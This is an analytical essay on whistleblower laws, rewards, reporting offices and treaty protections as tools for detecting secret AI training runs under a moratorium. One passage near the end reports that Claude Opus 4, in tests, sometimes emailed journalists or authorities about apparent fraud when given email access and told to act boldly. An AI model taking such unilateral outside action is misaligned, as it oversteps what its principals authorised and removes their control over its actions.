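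The first step can still be difficult, so Ganz and Koch would add a presumption from a Californian law, SB 497. If the employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, the court assumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This would help an engineer who reported a run on 1 March and lost their job on 15 April, but not if the dismissal came on 15 July, so a company could avoid the presumption by waiting. The EU directive has no such time limit. Once an employee shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to justify what it did.

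Companies could object that an employee who expects to lose their job might file a report to gain protection. The presumption is rebuttable, so an employer can produce warnings or reviews that it wrote before the report. The objection is stronger against the EU rule, under which a company might have to defend an ordinary dismissal years later.

### Compensation and penalties

The value of the double back pay in S. 1792 depends heavily on whether a court counts equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. An engineer with this income would lose about $1.1 million over two years out of work. If a court counted only cash pay, double back pay would be between $0.96 million and $1.25 million, so the doubling would do little more than replace the missing equity. If the court counted equity too,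 the engineer would receive about $2.2 million.

Both AIWI publications recommend that the law name equity explicitly. Shares that an employee received before the company grew may be worth much more than a year's pay. Senior staff usually have the most to lose and may also know the most about a secret project.

Many AI workers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal could force them to leave the country before a court heard their case. Gitau and colleagues propose giving these workers permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. Workers would need credible evidence of the disclosure and of what the employer did afterwards. The proposal would also allow early court orders, as California already does.

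Compensating a whistleblower costs a large developer very little. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with one company's annual spending of $6 billion on stock compensation. The payout would be 0.01% of that amount. They propose fines for retaliation of up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation for an organisation. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's current fine of $10,000. Ganz and Koch also want fines based on revenue, ideally paid to the employee who suffered the retaliation, but they give no percentage. LawAI's guide focuses on other choices and proposes no fines.

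The $10,000 fine for individuals looks too small, since it is less than a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Managers would have more reason to fear the criminal penalties that Gitau and colleagues add, which are up to one year in prison for deliberate retaliation and up to five if the victim had reported a substantial danger.

Ganz and Koch would also give whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for the disclosure itself. That immunity would not cover an engineer's earlier work on the forbidden run. A drafter who wants reports from inside a secret project would have to add immunity or a lighter sentence for participants who report it, perhaps only if they come forward before the run is finished.

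### How a reporting office would work

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker conclude that a whistleblower programme works better if it allows anonymous reports, advises people before they report, protects them, pays them, and has enough staff and money. Everyone in these cases spoke up, so the cases provide less evidence about what would have persuaded people who stayed silent.

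The European Union already has an office of this kind. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened what AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the first whistleblowing channel in the world for AI professionals. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of such models. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives its deadlines:

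1. The whistleblower submits a report in any official EU language, with documents and without a name if they prefer.
2. The office confirms receipt within seven working days.
3. Within fourteen working days, it tells the whistleblower whether it is competent to handle the case.
4. The office can ask questions through a secure inbox, which the whistleblower can answer while remaining anonymous.
5. The office explains what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

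AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. People outside the EU can also use the channel, though usually without the EU's protection against retaliation. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral. It admits that it cannot verify the protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the rules.

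The secure inbox is the most useful feature to copy because it lets the regulator put questions to an anonymous source, and a claim about a training run nearly always raises some. The European Commission also runs a separate channel for the public, the *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. A moratorium regulator could separate its reports in the same way, with a few specialists dealing with insiders while other staff sort complaints from the public.

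The deadlines would need to be much shorter than those in the EU directive. A large cluster can finish a forbidden run before the directive requires an office to confirm that it received a report. A moratorium office could answer within a day and decide within two or three days whether the alleged run was still active. It could then handle reports of active runs and plans to destroy evidence before reports of finished work. The EU directive allows authorities to prioritize serious breaches when they receive many reports.

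Someone in the office must be able to understand a whistleblower's technical claims. Ganz and Koch say that agencies should have technical AI expertise or ready access to it. For a report about a training run, an engineer would estimate the number of operations, check whether the chips could have done the work in the time available, and ask how the whistleblower knew that the job was training. Such people are scarce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. A moratorium office could borrow specialists from the team that verifies workloads, as long as they saw the technical facts but not the whistleblower's identity.

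Removing a whistleblower's name may not hide their identity. If only six people could open a job log, quoting from it narrows the search to those six. The EU directive therefore also protects any information from which someone could deduce who made the report. Before using a document, the office could ask the whistleblower how many people had seen it. The office should also explain the limits of its promise of confidentiality, because the directive allows it to disclose the whistleblower's identity when the law requires this for an investigation or trial. It would normally have to warn the whistleblower first.

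Telling whistleblowers what happened to their reports encourages others to come forward. According to Ganz and Koch, the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen. An office cannot reveal the date of a surprise inspection, but it can tell the whistleblower that it has accepted the report and, later, whether it has closed the case. It could also publish yearly figures on reports, outcomes and waiting times without identifying anyone.

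Some people want advice before they decide whether to report. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the EU rules, describe Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to experts without disclosing confidential information. Another service, Psst, stores a person's account of their concerns in encrypted form and can wait to contact them until others raise similar ones. This could help when several employees each know a small part of a project and none wants to be the first to come forward. The delay could do harm if the training run were already under way.

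### What to put in a report

Koivula and Koch advise whistleblowers to write a timeline, stick to facts, name the rule they think someone has broken and record any attempts to raise the problem internally. They also suggest taking legal advice first. For a training run, the report should let the office estimate the number of operations and compare the claim with other records. An invented report might contain the following:

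| Item | Example | What the office can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Hall 3 of a declared data centre | The chip register |
| Chips | About 2,000 H100s | The register and the hall's power use |
| Dates | Began on 1 September, still running on 31 October | Power records for those 60 days |
| Job records | A job number, logged as customer service | The developer's compute log |
| Signs of training | New copies of the same model saved every few hours | Snapshots of the chips' memory |
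| Source | The whistleblower manages the storage but has not seen the code | Answers to follow-up questions |
| Urgency | Staff plan to move the files on 15 November | – |

At 40% of peak speed, this run would have reached about 4 × 10^24 operations by 31 October. That is above the limit in the MIRI draft but below 10^25, which the run would pass in late January. Under a limit of 10^25, the report would give the regulator almost three months' warning.

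The whistleblower should separate what they saw from what they inferred. "I saw 2,000 chips" and "a colleague told me there were 2,000" lead to different questions. They do not need to fill every gap, because the office can obtain the missing records itself. Searching systems outside their normal work could alert the company and forfeit their legal protection.

### Leaks and malicious reports

Companies worry most that protecting whistleblowers would also protect theft. LawAI shares this concern because, if the law were too broad, a company could obtain a rival's algorithms or model weights by hiring one of its engineers. That would reduce the incentive to invest in research.

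Limiting who can receive reports and what whistleblowers may take answers most of this objection, since no whistleblower law needs to protect a report to a competitor. The reporting office could still leak, and it would be an attractive target for spies because it would hold secrets from several developers. The EU directive forbids authorities from using trade secrets for anything beyond following up on the report. The office can reduce the risk further by collecting less information. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whistleblowers only about a narrow set of topics that the parties agree on in advance. The number of chips, the dates and the size of a training run reveal little about how a model works.

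A false report could also do damage. A competitor's ally might invent a secret run to bring inspectors into a rival's data centre, or a dismissed employee might invent one for revenge. Under the EU directive, member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information and make compensation available for the harm. The authorities must protect the identity of the accused during the investigation, and the accused keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard.

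The word "knowingly" protects people who make honest mistakes, such as overestimating how fast the chips ran. If the law punished such mistakes, people would wait to report until they were certain, and by then the training run might be over.

Anonymity makes it harder to punish liars, so the office has to rely on checking each report. Suppose it receives 200 reports a year and only 10 are true. If it inspected every site, 5% of the inspections would find a violation. Now suppose staff first compare each report with the chip register and power records, and this check passes 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. The office would inspect 28 sites and find violations at 9, about a third. It would also miss one real violation, so it should keep rejected reports in case a second person describes the same site.

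## Paying for reports and how often insiders speak up

Legal protection at best gives whistleblowers back what their employer took from them, while a reward can leave them better off than if they had kept quiet. The United States already pays for reports of fraud in two ways. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigates a report itself and pays the whistleblower a share of the fine. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what they win.

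### A share of the fine

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency must pay people who voluntarily provide original information, meaning something they know or have worked out themselves, if it leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The whistleblowers in a case together receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects.

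The award percentage rises with the value of the information and the help the whistleblower gives investigators. It falls if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and rejected the claims of 275. These figures don't give a success rate, because an award often comes years after the tip. Awards also vary greatly from year to year, as the totals collected by Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, show:

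| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026, to early August | $88 million | 25, plus 2 whose awards the SEC did not disclose |

Three people received $77 million of the 2026 total, while 14 received less than $500,000 each. Each of these smaller awards was less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year, so an engineer at a leading AI company could not count on such a reward to make up for a lost career. Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for larger awards, told Wang that the SEC's current practice is "self-defeating".

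### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act punishes people who cheat the government out of money, for instance by billing it for medical care that nobody received. Violators owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. A whistleblower can file the lawsuit, and the government then decides whether to take it over. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

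The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record 1,297 whistleblower lawsuits that year. Whistleblower suits, including older ones, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. According to Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026), $2.3 billion came from cases the government had declined to join. But the government has not yet received all this money. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which has appealed.

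Letting whistleblowers continue a lawsuit without the government would be valuable under a moratorium, since many people stay silent because they expect officials to do nothing. However, the False Claims Act would rarely apply. A developer that pays for a forbidden training run with its own money has not cheated the government, unless it promised in a federal contract to obey the moratorium. Congress would have to write a similar right to sue into the moratorium law. Even then, a lawsuit would be far too slow to stop a training run that takes a month.

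Such a right might also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that whistleblowers who sue for the government are in effect improperly appointed federal officers. An appeals court rejected that reasoning on 1 September 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether these lawsuits take too much power from the president. Morgan Lewis expects the Supreme Court to face the issue soon. A program like the SEC's avoids this dispute because the agency brings the case itself.

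### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Congress has considered extending the SEC's model to AI chips. The Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would reward people, including foreign citizens, who report violations of American export controls. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. Whistleblowers could remain anonymous until they collected their award, which would be 10% to 30% of the fine collected.

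The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists its latest step in the House as "Held at the desk". A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Neither record shows a vote by the full House. Like S. 1792, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

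The rewards could be very large. IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill explains that export fines can reach twice the value of the illegal sale. It cites the chipmaker TSMC, which may face a $1 billion fine because front companies obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei. An independent firm discovered this by taking a Huawei chip apart. At 30% of the fine, the reward for that discovery could have been $300 million. Awards would be much smaller in most years, since the median annual total of export fines since 2011 is $29 million, enough for at most $8.7 million in awards.

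IAPS also points out that chip smugglers often work through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. This matters for a moratorium because these resellers may have no American assets to seize and too little money to pay a large fine, which leaves people who know about the sales with little financial reason to report them.

Some details of the Senate bill would not suit a moratorium. Outside firms that handle a company's compliance or internal audits can see much of what it does, but their staff would usually qualify for an award only 120 days after reporting the problem inside the company. A developer could finish several forbidden training runs in that time. The bill makes exceptions, for example when the company is obstructing an investigation. It also bases awards only on fines, so someone whose tip led the government to seize a warehouse of chips, but not to fine anyone,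 would receive nothing.

### A reward for reporting a forbidden run

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion secretly carries out a run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $14 million. An engineer with $2 million in company shares reports it under a law that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine collected.

| Penalty | Money collected | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
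|---|---|---|---|
| Fine equal to the cost of the computing | $14 million | $1.4 million | $4.2 million |
| Fine of 1% of revenue | $50 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Fine of 10% of revenue | $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Prison for managers and closure of the company | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The report may also fail. If it has a 20% chance of leading to a fine of 1% of revenue, the reward is worth $1 million on average at the 10% rate and $3 million at the 30% rate. An engineer who expected to lose all $2 million in shares would come out ahead only if the rate were above 20%. Most people dislike risk, and the money would take years to arrive, so they would want a higher rate than that.

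An engineer who owns shares in the company could lose money by reporting it, even if the company never retaliates. A large fine could reduce the value of everyone's shares, and closure could make them worthless. The engineer's friends who own shares would lose money too.

The main penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are closure and prison. If the government used only those, a program that pays whistleblowers from fines would have no money to reward people who expose the worst violations. Whistleblowers can go unpaid even when the law provides for fines. In 2025 the SEC approved an award for a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money from the violator. Someone whose warning stops a training run before it crosses the threshold might also get nothing, unless the law fines attempts.

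A legislature could instead pay a fixed amount from public funds once inspectors had confirmed a report. Ten rewards of $5 million each year would cost $50 million. The regulator could pay within weeks, and it could pay at least as much for an early warning as for a report of a finished run.

Fixed rewards would make staging a violation more tempting. IAPS considers staging highly unlikely under the chips bill because the reward comes only from the wrongdoer's fine. But with a fixed reward of $5 million, someone could spend about $1.4 million renting enough chips to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations, have a partner report it, and share the profit. The law should therefore bar rewards for anyone who planned the violation or colluded with the planners. It could still allow reduced rewards for staff who carried out orders, since they may be the only people who know about the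 run.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figures appear to come from an older edition of a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is the fourteenth edition of the survey, which began in 1996. Investigators who take part describe cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for.

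Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the 2,402 cases in the newest edition, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). Many tips came from customers, suppliers and other outsiders. Employees gave 55% of the tips, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, so their tips exposed only about 24% of the frauds. The survey counts every tip, whether or not a whistleblower law protected the person who gave it.

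The survey includes only cases that a certified examiner investigated, so it leaves out undiscovered frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), the previous edition, warns that some results may reflect which organisations hire such examiners.

A more important difference for a moratorium is that the employer is usually the victim in these cases. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing is helping the company, but would be accusing it by reporting a forbidden training run. Among whistleblowers in the 2024 edition who did not use a formal channel such as a hotline, 29% first told their direct supervisor and only 5% told the police or a regulator.

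Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, long enough for a large site to complete many forbidden runs. Automated transaction monitoring caught frauds in half that time but accounted for only 3% of detected frauds. If AI violations followed the same pattern, insiders would expose more of them than technical monitoring would, but later.

Hotlines seem to help. CFO Brew reports that in the 2026 edition, organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one. Part of the difference may have other causes, since only 24% of small firms have a hotline and larger firms may have better controls in general. Training may also matter, because 71% of the employees who reported fraud had received some.

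### Employees who exposed their own companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) provides a closer comparison. It examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, in which the company itself was usually accused of deceiving investors or customers. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%) but far below 40%.

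Dyck and colleagues also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often sue under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in industries where such lawsuits were not available. Rewards may explain much of this gap, but health care fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice, since a nurse can see that a patient never received a treatment.

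The same study has some of the best-known figures on retaliation. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. The sample was small, and whistleblowers who stayed anonymous may have fared better. Still, an engineer who reads these figures would have good reason to want anonymity or a large reward.

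Later research has tested whether whistleblowers and rewards improve enforcement:

- Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) compared enforcement actions for false financial statements with government records of employees' complaints. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, fines were higher and executives received longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may simply be more common in serious cases, and the study did not test the effect of paying them.
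- Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) looked at the SEC's reward program itself. They compared companies that it newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that similar state laws already covered. They estimated that the program reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

IAPS reads the research similarly and tentatively concludes that the program has reduced fraud and led companies to strengthen their own controls. It notes that three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards or reported to the program in 2021 had first raised the problem internally, so rewards don't necessarily stop employees from talking to their managers.

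### Would rewards work at AI companies?

Financial fraud usually benefits a few people at the expense of others, and most employees know it is wrong. Staff at an AI company, however, may believe their work will cure diseases, or that the world is safer if their company stays ahead of a less careful rival. Some could think that breaking a moratorium is the responsible choice. A reward would not change that belief, and they might see it as a bribe.

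Many AI employees are also wealthy. Someone with $20 million in shares has little use for another $1 million and a lot to lose if the company closes. Rewards are more likely to persuade people with less at stake, such as contractors, recent recruits, data centre technicians and employees of suppliers.

But many AI researchers worry about the technology they are building, and some, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, have already risked a lot of money with no prospect of a reward. For such people, a reward may matter mainly as insurance, because it would let them support a family if no AI company would hire them again.

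### The chance that at least one person reports

A simple model shows how the number of insiders affects detection. If *N* people know about a violation and each has a chance *p* of reporting it, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 insiders each independently have a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a secret can be hard to keep even when almost all of them are willing to keep it.

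| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies, but corporate fraud allows a rough guess. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later study by Dyck and colleagues, estimates that only about a third of frauds at large companies come to light. If employees expose 17% of those, they expose about 6% of all frauds. If 20 employees know about a typical fraud, each has about a 0.3% chance of exposing it. At that rate, there would be a 26% chance of a report from a group of 100 insiders. If rewards tripled each person's chance, roughly the difference between health care and other industries, the chance of a report would rise to about 60%. The assumption of 20 people is arbitrary, but the calculation suggests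 that a *p* of 1% could be too optimistic without rewards.

The chance of a report also depends on how long insiders have to come forward. If *p* is 1% a year, the chance that at least one of 100 insiders reports is 63% over a year but only 8% during a month-long training run. Preparation for the run gives them some extra time, and they can still report after it ends, but by then the model exists.

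### Loyal teams and small teams

The formula assumes that each person decides independently. But colleagues share a culture, a manager and often a view of why the project matters, so they may all stay silent for the same reason. Suppose half of all secret teams are so loyal that nobody would ever report, however large the team, while each member of the other half has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of a report from a team of 100 falls from 63% to 43%. If nine teams in ten are completely loyal and each member of the tenth has a 10% chance, it falls to 10%.

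A developer planning to break a moratorium would also choose its team carefully. It could leave out anyone who had signed an open letter about AI risk and pick people with large shareholdings. If it chose 20 people at random from the original 100, the chance of a report would fall to 18%. If it chose the 20 most loyal, each with a 0.2% chance of reporting, it would fall to 4%.

Secrecy inside the company lowers the number of witnesses further, because many employees might work on parts of the project without knowing that it is illegal. A data engineer who believes the files are for a permitted model does not count as a witness in the formula, but could become one if the regulator explains what to look for.

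Some effects, however, make reports more likely. Recruits who turn down an offer could expose a secret project, and so could employees who leave after a quarrel, who may be much more likely to report it than those who stay. Trust can also collapse quickly. Once one person has come forward, others may hurry to report before inspectors find them, especially if the law offers leniency only to the first.

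### Fewer people to notice

Automation reduces the number of people who need to know about a secret project. If AI systems took over enough work to cut the team from 100 people to 40, and each person's chance of reporting, *p*, stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one report would fall from 63% to 33%. With ten people, it would be 10%. Those ten would probably also be the most trusted, so *p* would fall too.

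This process was already under way in 2025. In August of that year, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude, the company's AI model, for about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work, so people still saw most of what was happening. The figures are self-reported and come from one company. AI models have become far more capable since then, and people now probably see less of the work.

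Some employees in the survey also said they now ask Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. Conversations between colleagues are one way that people outside a project learn about it. If an engineer asks an AI model instead of three colleagues how to fix a large training run, there are three fewer possible witnesses.

AI systems might themselves report or record violations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that in tests the model had sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about apparent fraud when testers gave it access to email and told it to act boldly. A moratorium could require AI research agents to keep records that the developer cannot alter, or to report forbidden work to the regulator. But a developer running a secret project could train the model not to report, cut off its access to email or use an older model that lacks this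 behaviour.

Physical work may be the hardest to automate, so a large secret site would probably still need technicians for repairs. They would likely hold far fewer shares than researchers, so even a $1 million reward could change their lives.

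## Reporting a secret project run by a state

Whistleblower laws depend on the state taking the whistleblower's side against an employer. A court can order a company to pay an engineer double back wages because the company must obey the court. If a government runs the forbidden project, or protects the company that does, that government also employs the prosecutors and writes the secrecy laws. It could classify the project and bring espionage charges against anyone who describes it to foreign inspectors.

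Independent courts may not help whistleblowers much, because judges tend to accept a government's view of what would harm national security. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who exposed Israel's nuclear weapons program in 1986, served his full prison sentence and then asked Israel's high court to let him leave the country. The judges refused because material they were shown had persuaded them that he still held dangerous secrets, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*.

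A would-be whistleblower may not be able to send a message safely. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted websites and anonymity networks such as Tor do not protect people whose government is filming them or has tampered with their computers.

Proposals to protect people who report secret state projects by treaty are older than the debate about AI. In 1958 the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a United Nations inspection service that would receive reports of illegal weapons from any citizen. Informants would get rewards, and asylum for their whole family. The physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, revived the idea for a ban on nuclear weapons. He wanted the treaty and each country's law to make reporting a citizen's duty, so that telling an international body about a secret weapon would no longer be treason.

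Governments have been reluctant to agree. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) reports that negotiators of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons did not adopt a proposed "Rotblat clause". Scher and colleagues note that neither the older Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection system built on it protects informants from their own governments.

### Article X of the draft treaty

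The MIRI draft treaty tries to fill this gap in its Article X. The article protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including public officials and suppliers as well as employees. It also covers relatives and close associates who help or are in danger. The parties must:

- prevent retaliation, which includes prosecution, imprisonment, violence and limits on travel as well as dismissal
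- treat any secrecy contract as void if it would block a protected report
- connect their own reporting channels to a secure one run by the treaty's technical body, which accepts anonymous reports
- offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, with travel documents and a safe route out

Mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing their identity without authorisation, would itself violate the treaty, so other governments would have a formal right to object if a state jailed one of its own citizens for reporting. This might restrain a government that mostly complies, but it would matter less to one already breaking the treaty by hiding a forbidden project.

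Scher and colleagues expect insiders to reveal hidden chips, banned research and forbidden training runs. They consider insiders most useful where a rival's intelligence agencies cannot easily look, such as inside military facilities. People on a secret project may also fear superintelligence, and the treaty article is meant to make it safer for them to act on that fear. The treaty probably needs insiders most for detecting banned research. In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

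Another paragraph of Article X undermines the protection. It requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China so that each can check compliance for itself. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would receive the report too. Even if the report were anonymous, the government might identify the engineer from the details, and it would have time to move the chips. The drafters could fix this by having the technical body withhold a report from the accused government until inspectors have reached the site.

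The engineer could report directly to the American government instead of the technical body, since the article also protects reports to another party to the treaty. But that would look much more like spying, and a Chinese prosecutor could easily describe it that way.

### Asylum and the problem of payment

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible and estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year. That timeline seems realistic for the asylum guarantee, which needs only legislation, but a channel that a determined security service cannot watch is much harder to build.

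The United States has offered asylum of this kind before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had worked on weapons or other high technology. Scher and colleagues would build on the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". They think the convention may need an amendment to make clear that people who report AI violations qualify.

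Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. A researcher who reaches a foreign embassy is still vulnerable if their children remain at home, which is a good reason to offer asylum to the family too, as Clark and Sohn's proposal and the MIRI draft both do.

Paying whistleblowers is more awkward. Scher suggests using the American program that rewards people for reporting securities fraud as a model. But Scher and colleagues left payment out of the draft treaty and mention it only as a possible addition, because states might see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A government that feared this could refuse to sign and could portray every whistleblower as a paid foreign agent.

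In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a way to reward informants without a rival buying their loyalty. The accused government itself would pay the informant a tax-free million dollars, worth more than ten million today, and would get the money back if the information proved false. However, a government that denied the violation would presumably refuse to pay, so a fund to which all the parties contributed would be more dependable. Rotblat doubted that rewards were wise, since they might encourage false reports, and thought people should report out of moral obligation.

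### Visits that hide who is reporting

Baker and colleagues have worked out the most detailed way for insiders to talk to inspectors while their own government is watching. If only whistleblowers visited the inspectors, the government could simply note who went in. Their answer is to have many employees visit, whether or not they have anything to report:

1. The inspectors set up a building near the developer's offices and control its physical security, so that the host government cannot listen in.
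2. The treaty obliges the state to send relevant employees there regularly for short visits.
3. Every visit lasts equally long. An employee who reports a secret training run comes out after the same number of minutes as one who has nothing to say.
4. The inspectors ask questions from a list that both sides have agreed. Employees may describe a violation, but they may not hand over models, data or code.
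5. Employees can also read what the state has declared about their own work and say whether it is true.

The last step matters because someone can expose a false declaration without knowing about the violation behind it. For example, an engineer might see that a job declared as a month of customer service ended after a week. To protect secrets, the declarations would sit on a single computer watched by representatives of both sides. Neither representative could see the screen, so the inspectors would not learn the program code and the state would not learn what the employee had read. The inspectors would take away only a hash, a short string calculated from the files, which they could use to check whether the state made the same declaration elsewhere.

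A state could cheat by sending loyal officials in place of the real engineers. Inspectors would check the people it sent against publication records and social media, test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require, and assess whether the number of people in each role is plausible. If the state left some engineers out or slipped in impostors, any genuine employee in the group could tell the inspectors, so the state would need the whole group to keep the secret.

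Interviewing a single developer's staff would take a modest amount of time. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model names 529 contributors. If each made four half-hour visits a year, the interviews would take about 1,060 hours, less than one inspector's working year. Baker and colleagues consider it impractical to invite everyone at the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has about 100,000 employees, so they would invite mainly the most relevant staff. They also suggest looking beyond the developers to experts in hardware security, because a state would probably need them to defeat monitoring devices. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 such experts, including graduate students.

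The visits hide who spoke, but a later inspection could still cast suspicion on the few people who knew. More seriously, the procedure works only for people whose existence the state admits. Scientists at a secret military site would never appear on the list of visitors, although former colleagues might tell the inspectors that these scientists had vanished.

Article IX of the MIRI draft would give the state more control over interviews by letting a researcher's home government oversee them, to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. Few people would accuse their government with one of its officials in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* instead calls for neutral places and guarantees of safety, which are better suited to getting people to report a secret project.

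Researchers also disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but Scher would fund research to improve lie detectors because even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look next. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better ones because governments could abuse them.

### Three secret weapons programs

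No one has tried any of these arrangements on a secret AI project, but insiders and exiles have exposed several weapons programs.

**Israel's nuclear weapons.** Vanunu worked for nine years in a secret underground plant at Dimona and took about 60 photographs there. British and American nuclear scientists who questioned him concluded that Israel had built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). Building that many had probably taken about 20 years. Before publishing the story, *Revealed*, the Sunday Times debriefed him for four weeks and had the nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby check his account for scientific flaws. Barnaby found it "totally convincing", and the flow rates Vanunu quoted matched the amount of plutonium he said the plant made.

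Much of this did not surprise American officials. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* show that they had discovered the Dimona project in 1960 and that Israel's cover stories dismayed them. Vanunu added detail and photographs, and experts could question him. But Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his evidence gave international inspectors no right to enter the plant, and they have never monitored it.

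By the time the article appeared in October 1986, Israeli agents had already kidnapped Vanunu. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement, according to Amnesty International. The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew* (2026) reports that Israel still has not let him leave the country. Before the kidnapping, he had spent weeks abroad with journalists and without any government's protection, so the kind of safe transit Article X promises would have had to begin with his first contact, well before publication.

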